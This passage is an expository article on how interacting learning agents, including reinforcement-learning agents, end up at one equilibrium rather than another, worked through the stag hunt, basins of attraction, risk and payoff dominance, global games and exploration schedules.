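# What determines which equilibrium interacting learning agents settle into

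## What does it mean for learning agents to settle into an equilibrium?

Equilibrium selection is the question of which of several equilibria interacting agents reach, and what process decides this. It comes from game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's result depends on what the others do. Many such situations have more than one stable outcome, or equilibrium. Drivers can all keep left or all keep right, and a team can get used to starting meetings on time or late. Some equilibria are better for everyone than others, but the worse ones are stable too. Game theorists developed the subject with people, firms and animal populations in mind, and it also applies to AI agents that each adjust their behaviour to the rewards they get while the others do the same.

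### The stag hunt

A game consists of a set of agents, a set of actions for each agent, and a payoff to each agent for every combination of actions. The payoff is a number that measures how good the outcome is for that agent. In reinforcement learning, the payoff is the reward.

The running example is a stag hunt. Two hunters choose at the same time, without talking, whether to hunt a stag or a hare. Catching a stag takes both of them, while either can catch a hare alone. The table gives one hunter's payoffs, and the game is symmetric.

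| | Other plays stag | Other plays hare |
|---|---|---|
| Play stag | 4 | 0 |
| Play hare | 3 | 3 |

An agent's best response is the action that gives it the highest payoff, given what it expects the others to do. The best response to stag is stag, since 4 is more than 3, and the best response to hare is hare, since 3 is more than 0. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of strategies from which no agent can gain by changing its own strategy alone, so (stag, stag) and (hare, hare) are both Nash equilibria. Both are strict, meaning that an agent that changes its strategy alone lowers its own payoff, by 1 at (stag, stag) and by 3 at (hare, hare).

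Usually an agent is unsure what the other will do. If it thinks the other will play stag with probability p, stag has an expected payoff of 4p, while hare gives 3 whatever the other does. So stag is worth playing only if p is at least 3/4, even though both hunters prefer the outcome where they both play stag.

The number 3/4 also gives the game a third equilibrium, in which the hunters use mixed strategies. An agent with a mixed strategy picks its action at random with fixed probabilities. If both hunters play stag with probability 3/4, stag and hare each earn 3 on average, so neither hunter can gain by changing. This equilibrium is not strict, and it is a fragile tipping point between the other two. If one hunter's probability of stag rises to just 0.76, the other's best response is to play stag every time.

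Nash (1951), in *Non-Cooperative Games*, proved that every finite game has at least one equilibrium if mixed strategies are allowed, but the theorem does not limit how many a game can have. Fudenberg and Levine (2009), in *Learning and Equilibrium*, point out that even if all players are rational, and all know that the others are, nothing guarantees that they expect the same equilibrium. In a stag hunt, for example, a hunter who expects the others to hunt hare does best to hunt hare too. Experience does tend to bring play towards an equilibrium. Fudenberg and Levine note that in many laboratory games, behaviour is much closer to equilibrium after several rounds than in the first. On their account, each player is trying to earn more while learning what the others do, and equilibrium, where it appears, is a by-product.

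### Four families of learning rule

A learning rule is the procedure an agent uses to change its behaviour based on experience. Most rules that researchers have studied in this context belong to one of four families.

In the oldest approach, best response to past play, an agent forms a belief about the others from their past actions and plays the best response to that belief. In fictitious play, the agent forms this belief by counting how often each action has been played. Suppose each hunter starts with an imaginary record of two stags and one hare. This puts the probability of stag at 2/3, below the 3/4 needed to make stag the best response, so both play hare. Each round then adds another hare to the record, so they keep playing hare. If the imaginary record is four stags and one hare, the probability is 4/5, and both play stag forever. In other versions, the agent considers only the last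 round, or chooses randomly but favours the better action.

A reinforcement learning agent needs no beliefs about other agents. It tries actions and repeats those that earned high rewards. In Q-learning, it keeps an estimate Q(a) of the value of each action a, and after receiving a reward r it moves that estimate part of the way towards r. For a game with a single situation, such as the stag hunt, the update is Q(a) ← Q(a) + α(r − Q(a)), where α is a small step size. The agent mostly takes the action with the highest estimate and sometimes tries another. Crawford (2013) notes in the lectures *Behavioral Economics* that such rules make no reference to the structure of the game, or even to whether the learner knows it is in one. The early rounds can matter a great deal. While both hunters still act at random, stag earns 2 on average and hare earns 3, so both hunters shift towards hare. Stag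 then earns even less because the other hunter chooses it less often. Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer (2024) describe this feedback loop in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, using a stag hunt with slightly different payoffs.

Policy gradient methods adjust the agent's action probabilities directly, in whichever direction raises its expected reward. If one hunter plays stag with probability p and the other with probability q, the first hunter's expected reward is 4pq + 3(1 − p). Its slope in p is 4q − 3, so the first hunter shifts towards stag when q is above 3/4 and away from it when q is below. In practice, a neural network outputs the probabilities, and the agent estimates the slope from samples of play.

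In imitation models, agents in a population copy those who are doing better, or, in the biological version, successful types leave more offspring. The standard model is the replicator dynamics, in which an action's share of the population grows at a rate equal to its payoff advantage over the average. If a share x of one large population plays stag and pairs form at random, x changes at the rate x(1 − x)(4x − 3). No individual has to reason about the game, or even choose, but Crawford observes that when such a process converges, the surviving actions are best responses to the population at that point.

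Agents have settled into an equilibrium when further learning no longer changes their behaviour. Their average behaviour can match an equilibrium even if they haven't settled. Fudenberg and Levine retell an example in which two agents earn 1 each if their actions differ and nothing if they match. Both use fictitious play and start from the same beliefs, so they always choose the same action and switch together every round. Each plays each action half the time, as in the game's mixed equilibrium, but they never earn anything, whereas the equilibrium would give each an average of 1/2 per round.

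### Basins of attraction

The basin of attraction of an equilibrium is the set of starting points from which a given learning rule leads to that equilibrium. For the imitating population above, the starting point is the initial share of stag players. Shares above 3/4 are in the basin of stag, and shares below 3/4 are in the basin of hare.

Two policy-gradient learners start with probabilities p and q of hunting stag, so the possible starting points fill a square. Both probabilities rise if both start above 3/4, and both fall if both start below it. Suppose one hunter starts at 0.9 and the other at 0.65. The first hunter's probability falls because its partner is below the threshold, while the second's rises, and the outcome depends on which crosses 3/4 first. When both adjust their probabilities directly and at the same speed, the dividing line is p + q = 3/2, so this pair, with a sum of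 1.55, ends at stag. The basin of stag is then a triangle in one corner with an eighth of the square's area.

The boundary between the basins depends on the learning rule as much as on the game. Programmers usually have the agent adjust a parameter that determines its probability of choosing stag through an S-shaped logistic curve. The probability then changes more slowly near 0 and 1, which bends the boundary and expands the basin of stag to about a fifth of the square, although the payoffs are the same. Shcherbinin, Redina and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Selection in Multi-Agent Policy Gradients via Opponent-Aware Basin Entry*, mapped the basins of their own stag hunt by starting ordinary policy gradient from each point of a 21-by-21 grid. The learners reached the cooperative equilibrium from 27% of the starting points.

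Their paper also explains why a proof of convergence doesn't settle which equilibrium the agents will reach. The result they build on, by Giannou and colleagues, guarantees that policy gradient converges to a stable Nash equilibrium if it starts close enough to one. In a stag hunt, that guarantee covers both (stag, stag) and (hare, hare). Each equilibrium has a surrounding region where convergence to it is guaranteed, but the result doesn't determine which region a run will enter. Zhang, Zardini and colleagues (2024) write in *Equilibrium Selection for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* that most research on multi-agent reinforcement learning has either designed algorithms that reach some equilibrium or put bounds on how bad the worst one can be.

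Convergence is not guaranteed either. A learning rule is uncoupled if an agent's adjustments do not depend on the other agents' payoffs. Fudenberg and Levine report a theorem by Hart and Mas-Colell that no fixed, deterministic, uncoupled rule running in continuous time can guarantee convergence to equilibrium in every game, though some randomized rules reach equilibrium with high probability. *Agentic Markets* (2025) shows that gradient learning can miss a game's only strict equilibrium from some starting points. Convergence is much more reliable in small coordination games such as the stag hunt, and in ordinal potential games, where a single function of everyone's actions rises whenever an agent improves its own payoff. *Basins of Attraction in Two-Player Random Ordinal Potential Games* (2024) assumes convergence in ordinal potential games and calculates the average size of each equilibrium's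 basin.

*The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion; Q-learning, Gradient Learning, and the Folk Theorem* (2024) suggests reading the size of a basin as a probability. This is sound if starting points are spread evenly and learning then runs without disturbance. But agents that begin from the same pre-trained model start in much the same place, so what matters is which side of the basin's boundary that place is on.

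### When there is nothing to select

In the stag hunt, both hunters rank the equilibria the same way, so the obstacle to reaching the better one is doubt about what the other will do. (Stag, stag) is a cooperative equilibrium, one in which the agents in the game do better together than in the alternative. The term applies only to those agents, so two sellers who settle into charging high prices are also at a cooperative equilibrium, even though their customers pay more.

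In other games the agents disagree about which equilibrium is best. Albrecht and colleagues use the example of Chicken, where two drivers head for each other and each can stay on course or leave the road. The two pure equilibria, in which neither driver randomises, give 7 to the driver who stays and 2 to the one who leaves. The mixed equilibrium gives each about 4.66. No equilibrium is best for both drivers, so they cannot simply be told to reach the best one. Nash's paper already contains a game of this type, with payoffs of 1 and 2 in one equilibrium and 2 and 1 in the other. He noted that "empirical tests" showed a tendency towards the first, but did not explain why. A possible reason, given his payoffs, is that an agent with no idea what the other will do gets a higher average payoff by playing its part in the first equilibrium, which is the intuition behind risk dominance.

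The one-shot prisoner's dilemma has only one Nash equilibrium, mutual defection. In one version, each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 4 and the cooperator gets 0. Each player therefore gets 1 more by defecting than by cooperating, whatever the other does. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, so it has no basin of attraction, though repeating the game can create cooperative equilibria.

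Hunters stuck on hare and prisoners stuck on defection both earn less than they could, but the remedies differ. Stag hunters need only one push across the boundary, because ordinary learning will then keep them at stag. Prisoners pushed into cooperation will return to defection under the same learning unless somebody changes the game. Albrecht and colleagues describe a check that tells the cases apart. The experimenter freezes every agent's policy except one and trains that agent to do as well as it can. If any agent trained this way gains by leaving the cooperative outcome, that outcome was not an equilibrium.

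### What might decide the outcome

Crawford considers which equilibrium agents reach to be the interesting question in most applications, and he answers that it depends on how they interact and on the details of how they learn. The wider literature contains six candidate answers.

- Payoffs. If hare paid 1 instead of 3, stag would be worth playing at a probability of 1/4. Payoffs away from the equilibria can count as well. *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* (2017) describes a harvesting game in which the length of time that corn stays young affects neither equilibrium's payoff. It does change what random behaviour earns early in training, and with it the basins.
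- The starting point, meaning the beliefs, estimates or probabilities with which the agents begin.
- The learning rule, which can move the boundary between basins even when the payoffs stay the same.
- Mistakes, including deliberate exploration. Under exact best response, agents at either strict equilibrium stay there for good. With occasional mistakes they can leave, and the long-run share of time at each equilibrium no longer depends on where they began.
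- Interaction structure, or who meets whom. Crawford takes a game in which one agent should be a "hawk" and the other a "dove". Two distinguishable populations, paired across the divide, settle on a convention about which side plays hawk, and every pair coordinates. A single population without labels cannot form that convention. It drifts to two-thirds hawks, and everyone averages 2/3, less than even the dove gets under the convention.
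- Time. An equilibrium can attract every nearby path and still be irrelevant in practice, because, as *Disc Game Dynamics* (2025) notes, convergence may be too slow for anyone to find the population near it.

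## What are payoff dominance and risk dominance?

In the running game, (stag, stag) gives both hunters more than (hare, hare), but hare is safer because a hunter who chooses stag alone gets nothing. Harsanyi and Selten's *A General Theory of Equilibrium Selection in Games* (1988) defines these two considerations exactly, as payoff dominance and risk dominance, and uses them in a procedure for choosing one equilibrium as the solution of any game. The theory assumes fully rational players who know the payoffs and must work out what the others will do before anyone has played, rather than learn from experience.

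### The cost of deviating alone

The payoff-dominant equilibrium is the one that gives every agent a higher payoff than any other equilibrium does. In the running game, it is (stag, stag). Some games, such as Chicken, have no such equilibrium.

Risk dominance compares what the agents stand to lose. Write d₁(stag) for what the first hunter loses by leaving (stag, stag) alone, and define the other losses in the same way. In a two-by-two game with two strict equilibria, (hare, hare) risk-dominates (stag, stag) if

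d₁(hare) × d₂(hare) > d₁(stag) × d₂(stag).

A player who deviates alone loses 3 at (hare, hare) and 1 at (stag, stag). The products of the two players' losses are 9 and 1, so (hare, hare) is risk-dominant.

van Damme (2002), in *Strategic Equilibrium*, shows that the formula is equivalent to a comparison of areas. Stag is the best response for both hunters only if each thinks the other will play it with a probability above 3/4. Those pairs of beliefs fill 1/16 of the square of possible beliefs, while the pairs that make hare best for both fill 9/16. In a symmetric game there is a quicker test, which is to ask what an agent should do if the other is equally likely to do either. Here stag would earn 2 and hare 3.

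The product matters when the agents differ. Suppose the second hunter would lose 10 by leaving (stag, stag) and only 1 by leaving (hare, hare), while the first hunter's losses stay at 1 and 3. The products are then 10 for stag and 3 for hare, so (stag, stag) is risk-dominant, even though the first hunter still needs to be three-quarters sure that the second will hunt stag.

Harsanyi and Selten also derived the formula from four axioms. One of them requires that games with the same best responses have the same solution, and payoff dominance violates it. Suppose each hunter receives a bonus of 2 whenever the *other* hunts hare. Neither hunter can affect its own bonus, so the deviation losses are still 1 and 3 and the best responses do not change. But (hare, hare) now gives each hunter 5 and is the payoff-dominant equilibrium. The slope that a policy-gradient learner follows, 4q − 3, equals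 1 × q − 3 × (1 − q). It depends only on the two losses and q, so the bonus would not change the learner's expected path either.

### Prior beliefs and the tracing procedure

For larger games, Harsanyi and Selten defined risk dominance through a model of how players form expectations. van Damme describes two stages.

In the first stage, the players know that one of two equilibria is the solution but not which. Each assigns some probability z to the others playing the first equilibrium and chooses a best response to that belief. Nobody knows the others' z, so everyone treats all values from 0 to 1 as equally likely. In the stag hunt, hunting stag is the best response only if z is above 3/4, so each hunter begins by expecting the other to hunt stag with probability 1/4.

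These expectations usually do not form an equilibrium, so the second stage, the tracing procedure, adjusts them. Each player's payoff becomes a weighted average, with weight 1 − t on the payoff against the initial expectations and weight t on the payoff against what the others now plan to do. The procedure follows the equilibrium of this artificial game as t rises from 0 to 1, when the artificial game becomes the real one. In the stag hunt, the expected payoff at t = 0 is 1 for stag and 3 for hare. Both hunters therefore plan to hunt hare, and neither has a reason to switch as t rises.

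Now suppose the first hunter expects the second to choose stag with probability 0.9, while the second expects the first to choose stag with probability 0.5. At t = 0 the first hunter plans stag and the second plans hare. As t rises, the first hunter puts more weight on the second's actual plan, and at t = 1/6 the first hunter switches to hare. The second would have switched to stag only at t = 1/2, so the procedure ends at (hare, hare).

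Because the method compares two equilibria at a time, it can produce a cycle when there are more than two. Suppose two players each choose A, B or C and get 3 each if they match. If they differ, one gets 2 and the other 0, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. A player who leaves (A, A) for B loses 3, while one who leaves (B, B) for A loses 1. The products of the two players' losses are 9 and 1, so A risk-dominates B. Similarly, B risk-dominates C, and C risk-dominates A. The results can be inconsistent because each comparison starts from new expectations about just two of the equilibria. Harsanyi and Selten resolve such ties by running the tracing procedure from the average of the tied equilibria. In this example, both players end up choosing at random and earning 5/3 on average, less than the 3 they would get at (A, A), (B, B) or (C, C).

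### Which criterion should come first?

When the two criteria disagree, the 1988 theory gives priority to payoff dominance, so it selects (stag, stag) in the running game. Harsanyi later abandoned payoff dominance. Harsanyi (1995), in *A new theory of equilibrium selection for games with complete information*, measures how strong an incentive each player has to use each strategy, uses this to estimate how probable each equilibrium is, and selects the most probable. The new theory avoids the cycles because it compares all the equilibria at once. Gold and Colman (2018), in *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games*, report that Robert Aumann had persuaded Harsanyi by arguing that even an agreement to play the better equilibrium need not hold.

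Harsanyi and Selten originally defended payoff dominance by arguing that risk matters only when players are uncertain about each other, and that an equilibrium that is best for everybody removes this uncertainty. This comes close to assuming the conclusion, because one hunter should hunt stag if the other will, and the other's decision depends on the first's in the same way.

Gold and Colman offer a better defence. They begin with the Hi-Lo game, in which two players get 2 each if both choose High, 1 each if both choose Low, and nothing if they differ. Almost everyone chooses High, but standard game theory cannot explain why, since High is best only for a player who expects the other to choose it. They argue that people in such games ask "what do we want?" and then do their part to achieve it. They call this team reasoning, and in a stag hunt it leads players to choose stag. Caring about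 the other player's payoff would not be enough to explain the choice of High, because the two payoffs in Hi-Lo are always equal, so giving weight to the other player's payoff does not change either player's incentives.

High is also the risk-dominant choice in Hi-Lo, by 4 to 1, so people's behaviour there doesn't favour one criterion over the other. Team reasoning works only if both players know that both are using it. If a hunter thinks the other has a 60% chance of being a team reasoner and will otherwise hunt hare, its best response is to hunt hare. Gold and Colman themselves doubt that anyone can show that rationality requires a player to identify with a group.

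The argument for risk dominance is that it relies only on individual self-interest. *Equilibrium selection in stag hunt games* (van Damme and Carlsson, 1993) describes a bet that wins $10,000 if another person accepts a similar bet and loses $90,000 if that person declines. Both people do better if both accept, but accepting makes sense only for someone who is more than 90% sure the other will accept. Van Damme and Carlsson expect that many people would hesitate even after talking it over.

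Collective reasoning can also undermine itself when there are more than two players. In an example of van Damme's, a third player can either end the game, which pays everyone 1, or let the other two play on. The pair then has two equilibria. The first pays all three players 2, and the second pays the pair 3 each and the third player nothing. All three would do better at the first equilibrium than by ending the game, but if the third player lets the pair continue, the pair's own collective reasoning leads them to the second.

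Payoff dominance is therefore a reasonable prediction for players who reason as a group and know that they do. Neither payoff dominance nor risk dominance follows from game theory's standard assumptions about players who each pursue their own payoff, but risk dominance can be derived independently from several models that add small errors or frictions to those assumptions.

### What small errors about payoffs do

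*Global Games and Equilibrium Selection* (van Damme and Carlsson, 1993) gives the best-known derivation of risk dominance. In a global game, chance determines the payoffs and each player observes them with a small private error. An action is dominated if another action is better whatever the other players do. The paper proves that in two-by-two games, as the errors shrink to zero, repeatedly eliminating dominated actions leaves only the risk-dominant action.

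For example, suppose the value of a hare in the running game, x, varies with the number of hares in the forest, while hunting stag still yields 4 or 0. Any value of x from −1 to 5 is equally likely, and each hunter's estimate of x is off by at most 0.1 in either direction.

1. A hunter whose estimate is above 4 hunts hare, because stag can never pay more than 4. A hunter whose estimate is below 0 hunts stag.
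2. Now take a hunter whose estimate is exactly 4. The other's estimate is equally likely to be higher or lower, and if it is higher the other will hunt hare. Stag is therefore worth at most 2 on average, so hare is better. It is still better for estimates slightly below 4, down to about 3.85.
3. Both hunters can work this out, so each knows that the other will hunt hare at any estimate above 3.85. Repeating the argument lowers the boundary to about 3.73.
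4. A hunter at the boundary always gives the other an even chance of being above it, so stag is never worth more than 2 there. The boundary keeps falling until hare is worth 2 as well.

The same argument from the other end starts at 0 and raises the boundary below which hunters hunt stag until it also reaches 2. Hunters therefore hunt stag if their estimate of x is below 2 and hare if it is above. The deviation losses give the same boundary, since they are 4 − x at (stag, stag) and x at (hare, hare), which are equal at x = 2. In the running example x is 3, so both hunt hare.

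Both hunters know that x is far from 4. But the first cannot rule out that the second's estimate is up to 0.2 higher than its own, and that the second in turn thinks the first's estimate might be up to 0.2 higher still. After a few more steps, this reasoning reaches values at which hare is the only sensible choice. The size of the errors affects only the number of steps. In two-by-two games, the distribution of the errors hardly matters, provided that the hunters consider it possible for either action to be dominant.

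Small errors select an equilibrium only if they concern something the hunters share. Van Damme and Carlsson also consider hunters who each have a small, independent chance ε of coming across an irresistible hare. In the running game, a hunter who has not met one expects 4 × (1 − ε) from stag if the other hunter also chooses stag unless he meets one. This is at least 3 if ε is at most 1/4, so (stag, stag) survives, and so does (hare, hare).

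Matsui and Matsuyama (1990), in *An Approach to Equilibrium Selection*, show how a population can select the risk-dominant equilibrium even when players make no errors about payoffs. Their players meet at random, care about the future, and must keep each choice for a short time. As that commitment becomes very short, a strict equilibrium attracts the population from every starting point if and only if it is risk-dominant. Rare mistakes in learning can also lead to the same equilibrium.

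### An experiment on cognitive noise

In most games everyone can see the payoffs, but Frydman and Nunnari (2025) suggest in *Coordination with Cognitive Noise* that players still make private errors about them because the brain represents the size of a number imprecisely.

In the experiment, 300 people in the UK each played 300 rounds against changing partners, without learning how any round turned out. Investing paid 63 if the partner also invested and 47 if not. Not investing paid θ, a number that both players saw and that changed every round. This is a stag hunt in which the payoff for hunting hare varies. Investing is risk-dominant when θ is below 55, and not investing is risk-dominant when θ is above 55. θ varied little for half of the participants and widely for the other half. If people spread a limited capacity for precision over the range of numbers they expect to see, the second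 group should perceive each number less precisely.

Investment fell smoothly as θ rose, by about 6 percentage points per point of θ in the first group and 4 in the second. This comparison uses only values of θ between 47 and 63, so both groups faced the same games. Partners also made the same choice slightly more often in the first group (63.8% of the time) than in the second (60.5%). Standard models in which people perceive payoffs exactly but choose with some error do not predict a difference between the groups.

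In a second experiment, players were paired with a computer that they knew invested only when θ was below 55. They departed from that rule in 15.2% of decisions, down from 31.8% in the first experiment. Frydman and Nunnari conclude that about half of the noise in the first experiment came from misperceiving θ and the rest from other doubts about the partner.

The results support the idea that people supply their own private errors, but they are weaker evidence that anyone goes through the elimination argument, because a player who assumes that the partner chooses at random would also switch at 55. People were also somewhat more willing to invest than risk dominance predicts. By Frydman and Nunnari's regression estimates, half of them invested at a θ of about 56 in the first group and 58 in the second. The running game corresponds to θ = 59, where the same estimates imply that 34% of the first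 group and 46% of the second would choose the equivalent of stag.

### Larger groups and more actions

The different ways of measuring risk agree when there are two players but can disagree when there are more. Suppose that hunting stag yields 4 only if everyone in the group does it, and that hunting hare yields a fixed amount. The table uses formulas from van Damme and Carlsson to show how high the hare payoff can be before each method switches from stag to hare.

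| Method | 2 hunters | 3 hunters | 10 hunters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation losses, with the group treated as a pair | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Harsanyi and Selten's risk dominance | 2 | 1.53 | 0.70 |
| Small errors about hare's payoff | 2 | 1.33 | 0.40 |
| Each other hunter independently 50% likely to hunt stag | 2 | 1 | 0.008 |

The methods differ in how much a hunter expects the others to act alike. In the first row, the others all do the same thing, so group size makes no difference. In the last row, they decide independently, and ten hunters almost never all choose stag. When hunters make small errors in judging the payoff, a hunter at the boundary thinks any number of the others, from none to all, is equally likely to hunt stag, and so gives a group of n a 1/n chance of success.

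Elimination also works in games with more than two players and two actions. *Equilibrium Selection in Global Games with Strategic Complementarities* proves that a single outcome still survives as the errors shrink toward zero in games where higher actions by some players make higher actions more attractive to the rest. But which outcome survives can depend on the details of the errors, unless the payoffs meet further conditions.

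*p-Dominance and Belief Potential* (Shin, Rob and Morris, 1995) introduced one such condition, p-dominance. An equilibrium is p-dominant if each player's equilibrium action is a best response to any belief that gives probability at least p to the others playing their equilibrium actions. The smaller p is, the less confident players need to be that the others will play their part. In the running game, (stag, stag) is 3/4-dominant and (hare, hare) is 1/4-dominant. In symmetric two-action games, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one that is p-dominant for some p below 1/2.

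The definition applies unchanged to games with any number of actions, and it cannot produce a cycle, because two strict equilibria of the same two-player game cannot both be p-dominant for a p below 1/2. But it may not select any equilibrium. In the game with A, B and C, each equilibrium is p-dominant only when p is at least 3/4.

Shin and colleagues proved that an equilibrium is the only one left if its p is below a number they call the belief potential, which depends on the players' information but not their payoffs. Roughly, it measures how strongly certainty about what to do in one situation spreads to neighbouring situations through the players' beliefs about each other. For the two hunters estimating the value of a hare, the belief potential is about 1/2, which is the probability that a hunter whose estimate is at the boundary assigns to the other's estimate being beyond it. Since p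 is 1/4 for (hare, hare) and 3/4 for (stag, stag), (hare, hare) is the only equilibrium left.

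## How much depends on where learning starts?

When agents learn in small steps and never make mistakes, their starting point and learning rule determine where they end up. In Harsanyi and Selten's theory, players instead reason their way to one equilibrium before play begins.

The simplest case is one large population whose members meet at random. Stag's basin begins at a share of 3/4, so a population that starts with 74% stag hunters ends with none. The learning rule hardly matters in this case. Golman and Page note in *Basins of Attraction and Equilibrium Selection Under Different Learning Rules* (2009) that the replicator dynamics and best-response learning have identical basins in symmetric two-action games with a single population. Under both rules, the action with the higher payoff spreads until no one plays the other, and only the speed differs.

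The replicator dynamics describe average movement, but real copying is partly random. Sandholm's *Stochastic Evolutionary Game Dynamics* describes one version of this copying, in which each agent occasionally looks at another and, if the other earns more, copies its strategy with probability proportional to the difference in payoff. Sandholm shows that a large enough population almost certainly stays close to the average path over any fixed stretch of time. This no longer holds over unlimited time if agents also make random mistakes.

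### Two hunters who learn separately

Two separate learners can start in different places. Let x be the first hunter's probability of choosing stag and y the second's. Under the replicator dynamics,

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(4y − 3)

dy/dt = y(1 − y)(4x − 3).

As under policy gradient, the outcome is in doubt only when one hunter starts above 3/4 and the other below. To find the boundary, divide one equation by the other and put each variable on its own side:

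(4x − 3)/(x(1 − x)) dx = (4y − 3)/(y(1 − y)) dy.

The left side equals (1/(1 − x) − 3/x) dx, which integrates to −ln(x³(1 − x)), and the right side works the same way. So the ratio of x³(1 − x) to y³(1 − y) never changes while the hunters learn. The boundary consists of the paths that run into the tipping point (3/4, 3/4), where the ratio is 1. Every point on it therefore satisfies

y³(1 − y) = x³(1 − x).

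Two curves through the tipping point satisfy this equation. One is the diagonal x = y, and the other pairs each value above 3/4 with one below it. The second curve is the boundary, because hunters on the diagonal move away from the tipping point. It pairs 0.9 with 0.542, for example, since 0.9³ × 0.1 and 0.542³ × 0.458 are both about 0.0729. If one hunter starts at 0.9, the other must start above 0.542 for the pair to reach stag.

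The area on the stag side of this curve is 3/4 − 3π/16, or about 0.161, so roughly one starting point in six leads to stag. As a rough numerical check, solving the equation at the ten points x = 0.05, 0.15, ..., 0.95 and averaging the boundary's distance below y = 1 gives 0.158.

### What moves the boundary

Every learning rule in the table below has the same two stable equilibria and the same tipping point. The best-response row uses a continuous version of fictitious play, in which each hunter's probability moves towards its current best response.

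| Learning rule | Share of starting points that lead to stag | If one hunter starts at 0.9, the other must start above |
|---|---|---|
| Best response | 0.083 | 0.70 |
| Policy gradient, adjusting the probabilities directly | 0.125 | 0.60 |
| Replicator dynamics | 0.161 | 0.54 |
| Policy gradient through a logistic curve | about 0.20 | 0.45 |

The differences come from how fast a confident hunter gives up on stag. Suppose the hunters start with probabilities 0.9 and 0.55 of hunting stag. Under the replicator dynamics, the factor x(1 − x) is small near 1, so the confident hunter's probability falls at a rate of only 0.07 while its partner's rises at 0.15. The partner crosses 3/4 before the confident hunter drops below it, and both end at stag. Under best-response learning, the confident hunter's probability falls at a rate of 0.9 while its partner's rises at 0.45, and both end at hare.

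In *Beating Price of Anarchy and Gradient Descent without Regret in Potential Games*, Sakos, Leonardos and colleagues (2024) prove that every rule in a family that includes gradient learning and the replicator dynamics converges to Nash equilibria in potential games. In a potential game, a single function of everyone's actions changes by exactly what an agent gains or loses when it alone changes its action. The stag hunt is a potential game whose function is 1 at (stag, stag), 3 at (hare, hare) and 0 when the hunters choose differently. Since all these rules converge in potential games, the choice between them matters because it affects the basins, the sets of starting points that lead to each equilibrium.

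Unequal learning speeds also move the boundary. If the second hunter learns much faster than the first, it settles on its best response before the first has moved much, so the slow hunter's starting point determines the outcome. The pair settles on stag if the slow hunter starts at 0.9 and the fast one at 0.2, and on hare if the starting points are swapped. As the difference in speed grows, the stag basin approaches a quarter of the square.

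Agents can learn at unequal speeds without anyone intending it. In the replicator equations in Hofbauer's *Equilibrium Selection*, the ratio of the two players' payoff scales acts as a ratio of learning speeds. Multiplying one hunter's rewards by ten doesn't change its best responses, but it makes the hunter learn ten times as fast unless the training code normalises rewards.

With a third action, the learning rule can matter far more than in the table, even in a single population. Take a game from a class that Golman and Page constructed:

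- A earns 1 against A, −10 against B and −0.1 against C.
- B earns −998 against A and 2 against either B or C.
- C always earns 0.

Everyone playing A is a strict equilibrium, and so is everyone playing B. If a third of the population starts on each action, C is the best response, so under best-response learning everyone drifts towards C, and the shares of A and B shrink together. Once A's share is below 0.2%, B becomes the best response and takes over. Under the replicator dynamics, B's very low initial payoff nearly eliminates it at once. With B almost gone, A earns more than C and takes over. Golman and Page prove that in games of this kind, the overlap between the two rules' basins of attraction can be arbitrarily small. For a specific class of coordination games, *Why Learning Doesn't Add Up* shows that giving agents even a small chance of using a second learning rule changes which equilibrium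 the population reaches.

### Averaging over starting points

If nobody knows where the agents will start, one option is to average the equilibrium payoffs, weighting each by the size of its basin, as Panageas and Piliouras (2014) do in *Average Case Performance of Replicator Dynamics in Potential Games*. In the running example, this gives each hunter 0.161 × 4 + 0.839 × 3, or about 3.16, barely more than the 3 guaranteed by hunting hare.

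In their own stag hunt, each player gets 5 if both hunt stag, 2 if both hunt hare, and 4 for hunting hare while the other hunts stag. The tipping point is 2/3, and they calculate that the stag basin covers 0.264 of the square. The average payoff is then about 2.79 out of a possible 5.

Panageas and Piliouras find much better averages in another class of games, in which two agents earn 1 each for matching on one action, w each for matching on the other, and nothing if they differ. Because w can be any size, the worst equilibrium can be arbitrarily worse than the best. But the best outcome is at most about 1.21 times as good as the average over starting points. If one agent at the centre of a star-shaped network plays such a game with each of its neighbours, the bound is 1.42 for any number of neighbours.

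These bounds do not apply to stag hunts. Subtracting 4 from a hunter's payoffs when the other hunts stag turns their stag hunt into the second kind of game, with w = 2. The learners' paths stay the same because the subtraction affects both of a hunter's options equally, but (hare, hare) becomes the better equilibrium. Learning does well on average in that class of games because the equilibrium with the larger basin also happens to have the higher payoffs.

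Panageas and Piliouras also describe the risk-dominant equilibrium as having the largest basin. This is true for symmetric two-action games but not for all others. Zhang and Hofbauer (2015), in *Equilibrium selection via replicator dynamics in 2 × 2 coordination games*, prove that the equilibrium with the largest basin must be either the risk-dominant one or the one that learning reaches when both agents start by playing each action with equal probability. In asymmetric games, these can be different equilibria.

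The method also works when some starting points are more likely than others, and their probabilities can matter more than the sizes of the basins. If every run starts near the centre of the square, the running example ends at hare every time instead of five times in six.

### What steady exploration does

So far the hunters have dropped an action once it was no longer worthwhile. Many learning agents instead keep exploring at a steady rate. A standard model is logit choice, in which an agent picks each action with a probability proportional to exp(b × expected payoff), where b is the agent's sensitivity to payoffs. At b = 0 the agent chooses at random, and as b grows its choice approaches an exact best response.

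A rest point is a probability of stag that reproduces itself when both hunters use it. In the running game, that means

p = 1/(1 + exp(−b(4p − 3))).

Solving for b gives b = ln(p/(1 − p))/(4p − 3). Between p = 1/2 and p = 3/4, the numerator is positive and the denominator negative, so no positive b has a rest point there. Below 1/2, there is exactly one rest point for every positive b. Above 3/4, the smallest b is about 3.59, at p = 0.925. The table below lists the solutions.

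| Sensitivity b | Mostly-hare rest point | Tipping point | Mostly-stag rest point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.28 | none | none |
| 1 | 0.06 | none | none |
| 2 | 0.0025 | none | none |
| 3.59 | 0.00002 | 0.925 | 0.925 |
| 5 | below 0.000001 | 0.83 | 0.992 |
| 10 | practically 0 | 0.78 | 0.99995 |

Stag has no rest point at a sensitivity of 3 because both hunters explore, and each one's occasional choice of hare makes stag less attractive to the other. A hunter with a perfectly reliable partner would choose stag 95% of the time. Against a partner who chooses stag 95% of the time, the hunter does so 92% of the time. The reply to 92% is 88%, and the next replies are 83%, 73%, 44% and 2%, so cooperation breaks down.

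Now suppose training starts with high exploration and slowly reduces it. At first the only rest point is close to random choice, so the hunters go there from any starting point. As b rises, this rest point moves towards hare, and the hunters follow it. By the time the mostly-stag rest point appears, they hunt stag only about twice in 100,000 rounds, so they end up at hare wherever they started.

### The logit path

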